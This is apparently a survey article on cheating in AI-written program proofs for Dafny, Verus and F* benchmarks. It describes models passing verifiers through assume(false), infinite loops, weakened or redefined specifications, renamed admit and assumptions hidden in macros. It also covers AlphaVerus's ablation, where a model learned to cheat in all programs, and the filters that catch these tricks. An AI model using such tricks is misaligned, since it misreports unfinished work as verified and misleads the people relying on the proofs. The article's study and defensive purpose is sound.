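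The proof strategies are eight pieces of written advice that the model can draw on after a failed attempt. One applies when a loop invariant describes the first i elements of an array, `a[..i]`, but the postcondition describes the whole array, `a[..]`. These are the same when i reaches the array's length, but Dafny often fails to infer this, so the advice is to add `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];` after the loop. This hint adds no unproved facts. An expert wrote the strategies by hand, and Banerjee and colleagues do not say which programs the expert had seen, so some of the gain may come from fitting the advice to the benchmark.

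So the 16-point improvement in the paper's abstract reflects proof search and repaired files. The diff-checker makes the successes more trustworthy, but a rejection can only remove a success or, if it doesn't count as an attempt, give the model another try. The breakdown of the improvement should also be read with some caution. The paper reports that the same two techniques add 12.26 and 33.64 points on HumanEval-Dafny with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 46 together, but it puts the total improvement there at 14 to 16 points.

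The baseline for the 16-point improvement is also unclear. The paper's abstract compares DafnyPro with "the base model", whereas Banerjee and colleagues, in an abstract for the Dafny 2026 workshop, compare it with the previous state of the art using the same model. The paper describes the baseline as a loop with verifier feedback but without pruning or proof strategies, and does not mention whether the diff-checker was on. If it was off, altered programs may have inflated the baseline's score, in which case the true improvement would be larger.

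### How much did altered code inflate earlier scores?

Banerjee and colleagues write that earlier results suffered from "overestimation due to 'cheating'", but they do not report how many answers the diff-checker rejected, how many of those would have verified, or what happens to the saved DafnyBench answers from 2024 under the new check. The altered loop shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

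Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results from papers, lists figures from *SEVerA* under *Dafny Program Verification on DafnyBench (test)*. These figures are second-hand and cover a test portion of the benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with scores on all 782 tasks.

| System | Verified | Verified with unchanged code | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 71.1% | 68.7% | 10.3% |
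| DafnyBench baseline | 84.0% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| SEVerA without the `noDiff` rule | 84.8% | 79.2% | 7.9% |
| SEVerA with the `noDiff` rule | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0% |

Requiring unchanged code lowers the DafnyBench baseline's success rate by 2.4 points, removing about 3% of its successes. The violation rate is higher, at 8.2%. If that is the share of answers with altered code, most of the altered programs did not verify. If 3% of Claude 3 Opus's successes in 2024 also relied on altered code, excluding them would lower its 67.8% success rate by about two points. This estimate is rough because an older model may alter code more or less often. If `noDiff` ignores added assumptions, excluding any answers that pass because of them would lower the rate further.

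Without the rule, SEVerA's gap is larger, at 5.6 points, or nearly 7% of its successes. SEVerA repeatedly rewrites its own agent program to earn a higher score, a process that favors any trick that gets past the verifier when the rule is absent. This may explain the larger gap, but one comparison can't establish that. With the rule, the zero follows from the design, because SEVerA returns the original program unchanged whenever all of the model's answers fail the check.

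The corresponding gap on HumanEval-Dafny is smaller. Wizwand's *Dafny Program Verification on HumanEvalDafny (test)* lists the baseline at 87.9% before the check and 86.9% after it. All the percentages on that page are consistent with a test set of 99 programs, which would make the difference one program. The introduction to the *SEVerA* paper also reports the 86.9%, as well as the 97.0% for SEVerA.

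Loughridge and colleagues do not appear to have answered the criticism. Their 2025 journal version still gives the 68% success rate, but it came out before DafnyPro. Two of DafnyBench's authors had by then also worked on dafny-annotator, a tool that avoids whole-file answers. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes how the tool tries one proposed annotation at a time at different places in the program and leaves the program unchanged if none of them works. A model that can only insert annotations cannot change `b := a + 1` to `b := a`.

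## HumanEval-Verus and AlphaVerus: what happened when the filters were removed

The DafnyBench papers show that a model can get past a weak checker, but not how this behavior develops over time. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, December 2024) follows it over several rounds in a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus and uses its accepted translations as examples for the next round. When the researchers removed the filters that screened those translations, the system came to rely on `assume(false)`. They also tested the system on functions from HumanEval-Verus, a collection on which later papers still report scores.

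### From worked examples to a test set

HumanEval is a set of small Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021 to test language models. HumanEval-Verus is a community project that collects hand-written Verus solutions to these problems, each with a specification and a proof. The Verus README recommends it to people who want to see Verus used on small, concrete tasks. In *Collecting small program verification examples*, Himmel (2025) announced a similar collection for Lean and remarked that, for this purpose, HumanEval is just a set of simple programming problems.

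HumanEval-Verus began as teaching material, not as a contest that needed rules for submissions. Aggarwal and colleagues don't mention any rule in the collection about `assume`, `external_body` or partial specifications. They took a snapshot of 49 programs from 4 November 2024 and split it into 85 functions, each with its dependencies. Each function became one specification-to-code task. Some of the 85 are helper functions or lemmas, so a system can score on part of a program without solving all of it.

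The model receives the specification and the definitions used in it, and must write the function body with its invariants, assertions and proof blocks. According to the prompt, the model may call existing functions but not create new ones, and should return only the new text. The prompt does not forbid `assume`.

Some of the hand-written specifications are weak. One task is to find the largest prime factor of n. Its specification allows any n ≥ 2, counts 1 as prime, and compares the result only with primes below n, so both 1 and 7 are valid results for n = 7. AlphaVerus's generated solution returns 1 for 7 because its loop tries the numbers from 2 to 6 and finds no divisor. The original Python problem excludes prime inputs, so the flaw matters little there, but the Verus precondition omits that restriction.

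### How accepted translations become examples

In 2024 there was almost no Verus code for models to learn from, and AlphaVerus was meant to produce some. Aggarwal and colleagues took the 782 programs in DafnyBench, dropped those that verify without hints, and had Llama 3.1 70B translate the remaining 562 into Verus. The model's weights never changed, so it improved only because its prompts contained better examples.

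At the start, the prompt held a Verus syntax guide and five examples from the Verus repository. In each round, the model wrote 256 candidate translations of every program. If none verified, the system took those that at least parsed and tried to repair them with a tree search called Treefinement, in which each step asks the model to rewrite a program in the light of Verus' error messages. The search favors programs with a high score:

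score = (verified functions − 0.1 × errors − 0.03 × warnings) / all functions

A file with two verified functions, one failing function and one error scores (2 − 0.1) / 3, or about 0.63. If a rewrite puts `assume(false)` at the top of the failing function, the error disappears and the score becomes 1, the same as for a real repair, provided Verus issues no warning. The search then stops because it has found a program that verifies.

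The system then added accepted translations to a pool and drew examples from it at random for the next round's prompts. It did the same with successful repairs, storing each broken program with its final, verified version and showing the model these pairs as examples of how to fix errors. By the end, the pool held 247 translated programs (44% of the 562) and 102 repair histories.

### Three filters between the verifier and the pool

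Because the model writes the specification as well as the program in translation, Aggarwal and colleagues put three filters after the verifier.

The first filter is a list of hand-written text rules. The paper gives `assume(false)`, the attribute `#[verifier::external]` and trivial preconditions as examples of what the rules catch, and argues that string matching is enough because Verus has few such features. But the same feature can be written in many forms, which is also a problem for DafnyBench's denylist. For example, a search for the exact text `#[verifier::external]` does not match `#[verifier::external_body]`, which makes Verus assume a function's specification without checking its body, as Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* explains. The full list may cover this attribute, `admit()` and assumptions other than `false`, but the paper does not say whether it does.

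The second filter prompts a language model to check whether the translation has the same preconditions and postconditions as its Dafny source, ignoring minor differences. Limits on input size count as minor when they prevent overflow. The prompt includes the example of a Fibonacci program, for which a limit of n ≤ 47 is reasonable but n ≤ 5 is wrong. The system samples 32 answers and drops the translation if enough of them are negative.

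The third filter is an "exploit model", which receives only the translated specification and tries to satisfy it with a trivial program, usually one to five lines that return a constant. If any of its 32 attempts verifies, the system discards the translation. In the prompt's example, a function that should compute a power of 2 has the postcondition `result == result`, which every number satisfies. A more typical case is an array function whose specification omits the length of the result, so that an empty array passes. The system keeps successful exploits in a separate pool, which grew to 579, and uses them as examples for later attempts.

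The exploit model does not use the translated body, and the comparison prompt focuses on the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, so the text rules are the main protection against an assumption inside a proof.

The filters also let through at least one wrong specification, which Aggarwal and colleagues print as an example of a successful translation. The Dafny original defines a sequence R that starts at 0. To get R(n), it subtracts n from the previous value if that value is larger than n, and otherwise adds n. The Verus version instead requires the result to be n(n + 1)/2.

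| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(n) in the Dafny program | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Result required by the Verus version | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The two agree up to n = 3 and then differ. The Verus postcondition fixes the exact result for each n, so a constant cannot satisfy it, and the exploit model had little chance of catching the mismatch. The comparison model should have flagged it. The translation prompt had also told the model not to change the specification. One bad example is weak evidence of how many of the 247 translations have the same problem, and Aggarwal and colleagues report no error rate for their filters.

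Later work suggests that such mismatches are common when models write Verus specifications. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 13,716 generated files from four systems, one of them an adapted AlphaVerus. They tested each specification for triviality, ran it against sample inputs and outputs, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted passed all three checks. The other 57.7% are not all wrong, because Verus can fail to prove an equivalence that holds. Failing on the sample inputs and outputs is firmer evidence of an error, and 23.6% of the accepted files did so.

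One of their examples would probably get past an exploit model too. The function should return the shortest list in a collection, but the generated postcondition requires only that the result have the right length. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], [9] would satisfy it. No fixed answer works for every collection, because the required length depends on the input.

### The ablation

To find out what the filters contributed, Aggarwal and colleagues ran the translation loop without them on 100 DafnyBench programs. At first, only one program used `assume(false)`, but the model soon learned "to use it in all programs". The verifier then accepted translations of a large fraction of the 100 programs, while the number of correct translations levelled off. The paper plots the counts for each round but gives no further figures in the text.

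The growth follows from how the loop selects its examples. A correct translation needs correct syntax, specification, code and invariants, and most attempts get at least one of these wrong, whereas an attempt with `assume(false)` in the right place only has to compile. The verifier therefore accepts a larger share of the attempts that cheat than of the others, and the pool fills with them. The next round's prompts then show more of them to the model, which imitates them. Repair histories teach cheating even more directly, because they pair an error message with a "fix" that only suppresses the error with an assumption.

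The number of attempts makes this worse. Suppose the model writes `assume(false)` in one attempt out of 1,000 and every such attempt verifies. With 256 attempts per program, the chance that a program gets at least one fake proof is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. If the rate rises to one in 100, the chance becomes 92%. Nearly every program can therefore have a fake proof while the model still cheats in only 1% of its attempts. The first round needed a much lower rate than that. If the ablation also used 256 attempts per program, a single cheating translation could have been one attempt among 25,600.

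Aggarwal and colleagues report that after they banned `assume(false)`, the model found other ways to pass. It left small gaps in the translated specifications, wrote trivial specifications, and tried rare debugging features, such as one that allows infinite loops. They give no counts for these behaviors.

An infinite loop works as a cheat because a postcondition only describes what a function returns. A function that never returns can't violate it:

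```rust
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> (m: i32)
    ensures m >= a, m >= b,
{
    loop {}
}
```

A verifier that does not require a proof of termination will not reject this code. Verus has since become stricter. *KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent versions require a `decreases` clause in places where older code had none.

The ablation is good evidence that the share of accepted programs can rise while the share of correct ones does not. Judged only by the verifier's verdicts, the system would have seemed to be getting better at translation. The ablation is weaker evidence about benchmark scores in general, because it covered only 100 programs and one model, and that model wrote its own specifications, so it could write trivial ones. On a benchmark with fixed specifications, a model can cheat only in the program body.

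More importantly, most benchmarks do not feed accepted answers back to the model. In DafnyBench, an accepted answer never appears in the prompt for another task. Without that feedback, a rare cheat stays about as rare as it began. The closest comparison in the ablation is the first round, where one program in 100 was a cheat, but those programs came from a 2024 model doing a different task.

This is only partly reassuring, because a model may have learned to cheat before anyone tests it. Developers now train models on answers that passed an automatic check, and a few false passes in that data may be enough to teach cheating. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study of open models, found that a model could learn to cheat when cheating examples made up just 1% of its fine-tuning data, and that the behavior came back in later reinforcement learning. The study used a different kind of task, so the 1% figure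 may not apply to proofs.

### The test scores rest on the verifier

The filters were part of the translation stage. For the test on the 85 functions, Aggarwal and colleagues describe only two steps, sampling 256 answers and then Treefinement, and they count a function as solved if any answer verifies. The public code, in cmu-l3's *AlphaVerus* repository, uses the same two steps to produce answers and has a critic model in a folder of extras. However, the examples in the test prompts had passed the filters, so they did not include the cheats that caused the ablation's results.

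AlphaVerus solved 28 of the 85 functions (32.9%). Sampling alone solved 23, and the same Llama model without the collected examples solved 10. With GPT-4o in place of Llama, the examples raised the result from 23 functions to 32. Because HumanEval and DafnyBench overlap, Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-4 look for similar programs and left those out of the prompt for each function to avoid leaking answers.

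The low scores are a sign that crude cheating was rare. After the sampling step, 62 functions remained unsolved, each with 256 failed answers, for a total of 15,872. An `assume(false)` at the top of the body would have made any of these pass if the rest compiled. Either the model almost never wrote one, or the test code rejected such answers and the paper doesn't mention it.

That does not show that every accepted answer is correct, and one success in the paper looks doubtful. The function `unique_sorted` removes duplicates from a sorted list. Its postconditions require the result to be strictly increasing and to contain every element of the input. The printed loop invariants establish neither, since they only bound the length of the result and require its elements to come from the input. The proof block that follows also asserts that the result is as long as the input, which is false for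 [1, 1]. Verus could accept this only if something in the file let it skip part of the proof, or if the listing differs from the program that Aggarwal and colleagues ran.

Treefinement's refinement prompt for translation asks the model to return the whole program. It forbids changes to the specification, except that the model may fix an overflow error by adding a precondition that limits the size of the inputs. This is sensible in translation, but on a test function it would alter the reference specification. If the test used the same prompt, some of the five additional functions solved with Treefinement may have been verified for fewer inputs than the task required.

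### Later results on the same functions

All three AlphaVerus researchers also worked on the next system, PSV-Verus, which Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. One model invents new specifications, and a second, with three billion parameters, tries to solve them. Unlike AlphaVerus, PSV-Verus changes the solver's weights by training it in each round on the solutions that Verus accepted, at most one per specification.

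This is a stronger form of the feedback loop in the ablation, yet Wilf and colleagues call the verifier's signal "sound" and "non-exploitable". They argue that an accepted program meets its specification for all inputs, but that holds only for programs without trusted constructs. The description of the method includes a check that the invented specifications are well formed, but no filter for trusted constructs.

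Their results are nevertheless evidence against a collapse like the one in the ablation. A solver that had learned to open every function with `assume(false)` would pass nearly every task on the first attempt. In the largest run, with 32,000 new specifications per round, PSV-Verus passed 26.3% of first attempts on the HumanEval functions. Wilf and colleagues also trained a version on all generated solutions, accepted or not, and its first-attempt rate fell from 16.2% to 7.8%. The verifier's signal is therefore clearly useful for training, but these results don't show whether all the accepted programs are genuine, because the same verifier also graded the test.

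In the most recent result, from May 2026, Liu and colleagues report that KVerus solved 54 of 85 HumanEval-Verus tasks. KVerus looks up relevant definitions and lemmas before it writes a proof, then uses the verifier's errors to repair it. The code is already given, so this is a hint-completion task and the 54 can't be compared with AlphaVerus's 28.

| Source | System | The model must write | Attempts per task | Solved |
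|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B with a few examples | Code and proof | 256 | 11.8% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | AlphaVerus with Llama 3.1 70B | Code and proof | 256, then Treefinement | 32.9% |
| Wilf and colleagues | PSV-Verus, trained on Dafny translations | Code and proof | 10 | 23.1% |
| Wilf and colleagues | PSV-Verus, largest run, trained from the test specifications | Code and proof | 10 | 34.5% |
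| Liu and colleagues | KVerus | Proof only | Repeated repair | 63.5% |

In the same comparison, AutoVerus, an earlier proof generator, solved 38 tasks and AlphaVerus only 4. Oddly, AlphaVerus did much worse when given the code than when it had to write the code itself. The number of attempts, the underlying model or the newer version of Verus may explain this. Liu and colleagues found that Verus updates had broken parts of Verus-Bench, which needed more than 400 lines revised before it ran on the latest release.

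KVerus's automated workflow ends when Verus accepts the proof. When Liu and colleagues applied it to Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust, the project's developers also reviewed each proof before merging it. They accepted proofs for 23 previously unverified functions. The review also uncovered incorrect specifications that people had to repair, a kind of error that a count of accepted proofs cannot reveal.

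## Verus and F* proof tasks: checking that the specification is unchanged

The tests on HumanEval-Verus counted a task as solved when Verus accepted the answer, although a stricter check already existed. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes proofs for given Rust code, a suite of 150 tasks to test it on, and a tool called Lynette that compares each answer with the original file.

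### AutoVerus and its 150 tasks

The suite, Verus-Bench, consists of hint-completion tasks on small Rust programs. Yang and colleagues translated 78 of the programs from a Dafny version of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 38 from Diffy, a set of C programs with arrays and loops. Another 11 come from Clover and 23 from Verus tutorials and libraries. They left out 88 candidate tasks that Verus could prove without hints. DafnyBench kept such tasks, so a model that returns every file unchanged scores 26.9% on DafnyBench and 0% on Verus-Bench.

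With GPT-4o, AutoVerus solved 137 of the 150 tasks (91.3%) in up to three runs each. Repeated prompting of the same model solved 67.

Yang and colleagues found it hard to stop the models from editing the given code. In one Diffy program, a loop sets a running sum to 0 when i is 0 and adds a[i] in each later round. GPT-4 tended to set the sum to 0 before the loop and add a[i] in every round. The new loop's invariant needs no special case for the first round, but the edit changes the result because the original never adds a[0]. If a is [5, 1] and i starts at 0, the original loop ends with a sum of 1 and GPT-4's version with 6.

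Lynette catches such edits by comparing parsed programs, as DafnyPro's diff-checker later did for Dafny. It makes three checks:

1. It deletes the ghost code from both files and compares the syntax trees of what remains. Ghost code is everything that Verus uses for verification and the compiler discards, such as specifications, invariants and lemmas.
2. It compares the preconditions and postconditions.
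3. It searches the answer for `admit` and `assume`.

New lemmas are ghost code, so the first check allows them. AutoVerus needs to be able to add lemmas. For example, to rule out overflow in a Fibonacci program, GPT-4o wrote a lemma that Fibonacci numbers never decrease and proved it after several repairs.

However, the functions that a specification refers to are ghost code too. The Fibonacci program has the precondition `fibo_fits_i32(n)`, which a separate function defines to mean that the nth Fibonacci number is below 2³¹. If a model redefined `fibo_fits_i32` to return `false`, the executable code and the text of the precondition would stay the same, and Verus would accept any body. This is the same trick as redefining `sorted` in DafnyBench's binary search. The three checks, as Yang and colleagues describe them, would not stop it.

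In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote 2,637 candidate proofs. Lynette rejected 326 of them (12.4%) as "unsafe", the paper's term for answers that change the code or the specification. This is close to the violation rates of 8% to 10% listed for systems tested on DafnyBench. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the 326 would have verified, so the figure is not a rate of invalid passes. It also includes drafts from the middle of the repair process and is not broken down by type of edit.

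### A stricter version of Lynette

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) reuses Lynette but describes it differently. According to the paper, Lynette also compares the bodies of specification functions, which would stop the `fibo_fits_i32` trick, but deliberately leaves proof bodies unchecked, so `proof { admit(); }` would pass. Lynette may have changed since 2024, or the search for `admit` may be a separate function that the structural comparison does not include.

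They therefore added their own check, which rejects any trusted construct that appears in the answer but not in the task. It covers `external_body`, `assume` and `admit`, and detects two ways of hiding them. In the first, a model imports `admit` under another name, such as `shh`, and calls that instead. In the second, it puts `assume(false)` inside a macro, which the Rust compiler expands before Verus processes the code. A plain text search would easily find the second, but a search of the syntax tree might not, because Rust parsers usually leave the inside of a macro unparsed. There are therefore reasons to use both kinds of search.

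Strelbytska and colleagues tested eleven models on Verus-Bench and ran these checks on every file that verified. Each model had three independent tries per task, with up to ten rounds of verification in each. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.3% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 98.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro 97.3%. These results are somewhat reassuring about the suite, because they show that a model can solve nearly all of it without the forbidden edits. However, the tasks have been public since 2024, so the models may have seen solutions. The results are also less informative about weaker models, which have more unsolved tasks on which to try a shortcut.

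### Comparing specifications by hash

VeruSyn, the system in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, generates Verus programs as training data and filters out the ones that cheat. It too compares syntax trees, but it first reduces each specification to a hash, a short code computed from the specification's content. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. It parses the input program and the model's output.
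2. For each function in the input, it looks for a function of the same name in the output. If there is none, it rejects the output.
3. It computes a hash for both versions of the function's specification. Each leaf of the syntax tree, such as a variable name, gets the hash of its text. Every other node gets the hash of its type, such as "comparison", combined with the hashes of the nodes below it.
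4. If the two results differ for any function, it rejects the output.

Take the postcondition `m >= a && m >= b` from the `Max` example. Extra spaces leave every leaf as it was, so the hash stays the same. If a model deletes `&& m >= b`, the top of the tree changes and so does the hash. It also changes if the model writes `a <= m` instead of `m >= a`, although the meaning is identical. The comparison therefore rejects some harmless rewording, but a model that follows its instructions has no reason to reword a specification. (The pseudocode combines hashes with the symbol `|`, which presumably means joining them end to end. A literal bitwise OR would give almost all long specifications the same hash.)

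The VeruSyn paper describes changes to the specification as the most common form of cheating. In one case, a model deleted the word `ensures`, so Verus read the postconditions as additional preconditions and assumed them instead of proving them. Every original condition was still in the file, so a checker that only looked for each condition's text would have missed the change. The hash differs because the conditions are now in a different part of the syntax tree.

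The algorithm, as printed, compares neither executable code nor the bodies of specification functions. In one of the paper's examples, `rolling_max` takes a list of numbers and returns, for each position, the largest number so far. Its postconditions require the result to have the same length as the input and every entry to equal the value of a specification function called `seq_max`. A model could exploit both omissions by redefining `seq_max` to return 0 and then returning a list of zeros. The text of the specification would be unchanged, and the hashes would match.

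In the actual example, the model cheated by placing an infinite loop before the return statement. VeruSyn relies on newer versions of Verus to prevent this, since they require a termination proof for each loop. Lynette's first check would reject the loop under any version of Verus because it adds to the executable code.

### The assumption in `below_threshold`

VeruSyn's second rule forbids the model to add assumptions. The example is a function that reports whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold t:

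```rust
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures result == (forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t),
{
    for i in 0..l.len() {
        if l[i] >= t { return false; }
    }
    assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
    true
}
```

The function has two exits. At `return false`, Verus can prove that l[i] ≥ t for the current i, so not all the numbers are below t and `false` is the right answer. At the final `true`, Verus must prove that every number is below t. The loop has no invariant that records this, so the proof would fail without the `assume`. The `assume` supplies the missing fact, and Verus reports success.

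An honest proof needs one more line in the loop and no `assume`:

```rust
invariant forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> l[j] < t,
```

Before the first iteration, i is 0, so the invariant covers no numbers and holds trivially. If an iteration ends without returning, then l[i] < t, so the invariant also holds for i + 1. After the last iteration, i equals the length of the list, so the invariant is the fact that the model assumed.

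The program and the assumption in this example are both correct, but the answer is an invalid pass because the same `assume` would also make an incorrect program verify. If the loop started at 1 instead of 0, it would never run for the list [9] and a threshold of 5. The program would then return `true` even though 9 is not below 5, and Verus would still accept it.

Neither the specification nor the executable code has changed here, so only a search for assumptions can find the problem. A search for the exact text `assume(false)` would miss it. VeruSyn searches both the input and the output for `assume`, `admit`, `external_body`, `axiom` and `assert(false)`, and rejects an output that has added any. The input to `below_threshold` contains none of these and the output contains one, so VeruSyn rejects the output.

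Under this relative rule, a file that already contains an assumption can still pass, which solves a problem that DafnyBench left open. But the rule's strength depends on what the checker compares. If it only counts keywords, a model could change an existing `assume(x < 100)` to `assume(false)`, or prove one assumption and add a different one elsewhere, without changing the count. Comparing the content and position of each assumption would prevent both. The paper mentions finding "all the places" where the keywords occur, which suggests more than a count, but it gives no algorithm for this rule.

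### Why `assert(false)` is not an assumption

One of the five constructs that VeruSyn looks for, `assert(false)`, does not belong with the others. `assume(false)` makes Verus accept a contradiction without proof, but Verus has to prove `assert(false)`, which it can do only if the facts known at that point already contradict each other.

This is how a proof by contradiction normally ends. The following lemma states that if a and b are not negative and a² is smaller than b², then a is smaller than b:

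```rust
proof fn lemma_smaller_square(a: int, b: int)
    requires 0 <= a, 0 <= b, a * a < b * b,
    ensures a < b,
{
    if a >= b {
        assert(a * a >= b * b) by (nonlinear_arith)
            requires a >= b, b >= 0, {};
        assert(false);
    }
}
```

The proof is by contradiction. If a ≥ b, then a² ≥ b², which contradicts the precondition, so this case is impossible and `assert(false)` succeeds. The lemma is true, and the proof needs no assumption beyond the precondition. VeruSyn's rule would still reject the file if the lemma was not in the input, because the output would then contain a new `assert(false)`.

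Treating `assert(false)` as a warning sign makes some sense, because it also succeeds after an infinite loop, under an impossible precondition, or after an assumption that contradicts something else. But in those cases the contradiction comes from another line, and deleting `assert(false)` would not repair the proof. It would be more useful for the checker to insert its own `assert(false)` at the start of a function. If Verus proves it there, the preconditions contradict each other.

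Rejecting some valid proofs hardly matters for VeruSyn, which generated 43.2 million programs. In a benchmark, the same rule would count valid answers as failures, more often on tasks that need proofs by contradiction. The problem is limited because `assert(false)` is often optional. In the lemma above, Verus already has two contradictory facts before it reaches that line and can finish without it. But a model can't follow the rule unless the prompt states it, and VeruSyn's printed prompts do not.

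The VeruSyn paper gives no rate of detected cheating. Its statistics count the generated, distinct and verified programs, but don't separately count those that the cheat checker removed. The paper does say that small models are especially prone to cheating, and that without the filter a model tends to cheat more and more as training goes on, which agrees with AlphaVerus's experiment.

It is also unclear whether the filter was applied to the test scores. The paper describes it as part of data generation, and counts a test task as solved if Verus accepts any of up to 600 outputs from the model. It justifies this many attempts by stating that Verus identifies correct proofs "without false positives", although its own appendix shows several. By this measure, VeruSyn's small fine-tuned model solved 83% of Verus-Bench and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76%. If the filter was not applied, both figures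 may include invalid passes, and the fine-tuned model's may include more.

### Agents, and tasks that contain assumptions

The rules are harder to enforce when the model works as an agent that can edit files and run commands. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), whose 849 tasks come from real Rust systems, the prompt for the simplest agents forbids changing preconditions, postconditions or executable code, and forbids using `admit` or `assume`. It does not mention `external_body`, for example. These agents can also run the cheat checker themselves. This lets them correct accidental violations before submitting, but also lets them find out which forbidden edits the checker misses.

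Strelbytska and colleagues guard against a more direct attack, in which the agent tampers with the check. They run the proof-writing agent, the reviewing agent and the checking scripts under three separate user accounts, and only the scripts' account can accept a proof.

Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *SeVerus*, build tasks for which VeruSyn's relative rule would fail completely. They take a verified Rust project and remove parts of its proofs. Where they remove a lemma's proof but keep its statement, they put `assume(false)` in place of the proof so that the rest of the project still verifies. The agent must replace that line with a proof. An agent that returned the project untouched would add no assumptions, and Verus would accept the result. The checker must therefore require the agent to remove these assumptions, but allow any that the original developers intended. SeVerus' checker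 also rejects changed code and weakened specifications.

SeVerus also shows how much a success rate depends on the help a task provides. Each proof target has a series of levels, from a first level with one missing lemma to a final level with no supporting lemmas. With a budget of $5 per attempt, the strongest agent solved the final level for 52 of 60 sampled targets. But the other eight had by far the longest series, and Silva and colleagues estimate that the agent could reliably solve only 35% of all levels.

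The table shows how three of the Verus checks, as their developers describe them, would deal with different edits.

| Edit | Lynette in 2024 | VeruSyn's rules | Lynette as extended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken a postcondition | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Change the executable code | Rejects | No rule described | Rejects |
| Redefine a function used in the specification | No rule described | No rule described | Rejects |
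| Add `assume(P)` | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Add an `external_body` lemma that ensures `false` | No rule described | Rejects | Rejects |
| Call `admit` under another name | Depends on the search | Depends on the search | Rejects |
| Add an honest `assert(false)` | Allows | Rejects | No rule described |

### F*: a fixed type as the specification

Because F* specifications are types, a benchmark can fix the type and leave the rest to the model. In *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming*, Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues (2024) collected about 32,000 definitions from eight open-source projects, including cryptographic code used in Linux and Firefox. For each definition, the model receives the type and some of the surrounding code and has to write the definition itself. Like Yang and colleagues, they left out proofs that the solver finds unaided.

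Here is a small example, adapted from theirs:

```fstar
let rec append_count (#a: eqtype) (xs ys: list a) (v: a)
  : Lemma (count v (append xs ys) = count v xs + count v ys)
  = match xs with
    | [] -> ()
    | _ :: rest -> append_count rest ys v
```

The first two lines are the type, which states that the number of times v occurs in two joined lists is the sum of its occurrences in each. The model writes the remaining lines. If the first list is empty, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the definition calls itself on the rest of the list, which proves the same fact for a shorter list, and the solver does the remaining arithmetic.

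In the F* tasks, the model can't weaken the specification, because F* checks its answer against the original type. It also can't redefine `count` or `append`, because the harness (the program that runs F* on each answer) loads the earlier definitions from compiled files. In DafnyBench, by contrast, a model could redefine `sorted`. The F* tasks don't include a program that the model must leave unchanged. Any definition with the right type is acceptable, so these are specification-to-code tasks.

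How much a pass shows therefore depends on the type. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that for the type `nat -> nat`, which accepts any function from natural numbers to natural numbers, a function that always returns 42 would succeed. They sort the tasks into three classes. Simple types such as this one have many trivial solutions. Dependent types can specify behavior in detail, for example that a function returns a sorted rearrangement of its input. The third class is propositions, such as the one above, for which all complete proofs are equally good. Simple types make up 21% of the main test set and 8% of a second set, drawn from two projects excluded from the training data.

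The harness has a rule against trusted constructs. Chakraborty and colleagues list "verifying that solutions do not use escape hatches" such as `admit()` and `assume` among the problems they had to solve. They do not give a full list of these constructs, describe how the harness detects them, or report how many answers the rule rejected. A search for only those two terms would miss options such as `admit_smt_queries`, which make F* skip the solver's proofs.

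Building tasks out of existing libraries allows another kind of false success, because the library already contains the lemma that the model has to prove. If the harness loaded the whole library, the model could prove `append_count` by calling the original `append_count`, or the solver might use the original on its own. Such a proof contains no unproved assumption, and the theorem is true, but the model has not done the task. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore changed F* so that it can load a compiled file only up to the definition in question. They warn that this leak and the escape hatches are hard to notice during development, because both inflate scores without ever making a correct answer fail.

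With ten attempts per task, GPT-4 solved 36.4% of the main test set and 28.5% of the second set. A fine-tuned version of StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 44.0% and 32.9%. All the models did best on simple types, where the specification demands least, and worst on propositions. The main test set has more tasks with simple types, which may explain a little of the gap between the sets. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the lack of similar examples for the second set.

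### Grading trust instead of banning it

All these benchmarks treat a new assumption as a failure. That is reasonable for a small program such as `below_threshold`, which has a full proof that needs no outside code, but less so when the model has to verify software that Verus can't fully analyse. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used language models to verify doubly linked lists in Rust, in which each element refers to both neighbours. Some versions use raw pointers or a library's own list type. Verus only partly supports these, so Antoneac and colleagues instructed the agent to mark functions that use them as `external_body`, write precise specifications for them and document where the proof stops.

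They then grade each result by how much of it is trusted:

- **None:** no `assume` and no `external_body`.
- **Narrow:** a small, isolated helper is trusted, and Verus proves the main functions that change the list.
- **Moderate:** some of the functions that change the list rely on assumptions.
- **Full:** most or all of those functions are `external_body`.

The table lists their six runs.

| List version | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Grade |
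|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array index | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | Moderate |
| Array index | Claude 4.8, first prompt | 0 | 0 | None |
| Array index | Claude 4.8, second prompt | 0 | 0 | None |
| Array index | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | Moderate |
| Standard library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | Full |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | Full |

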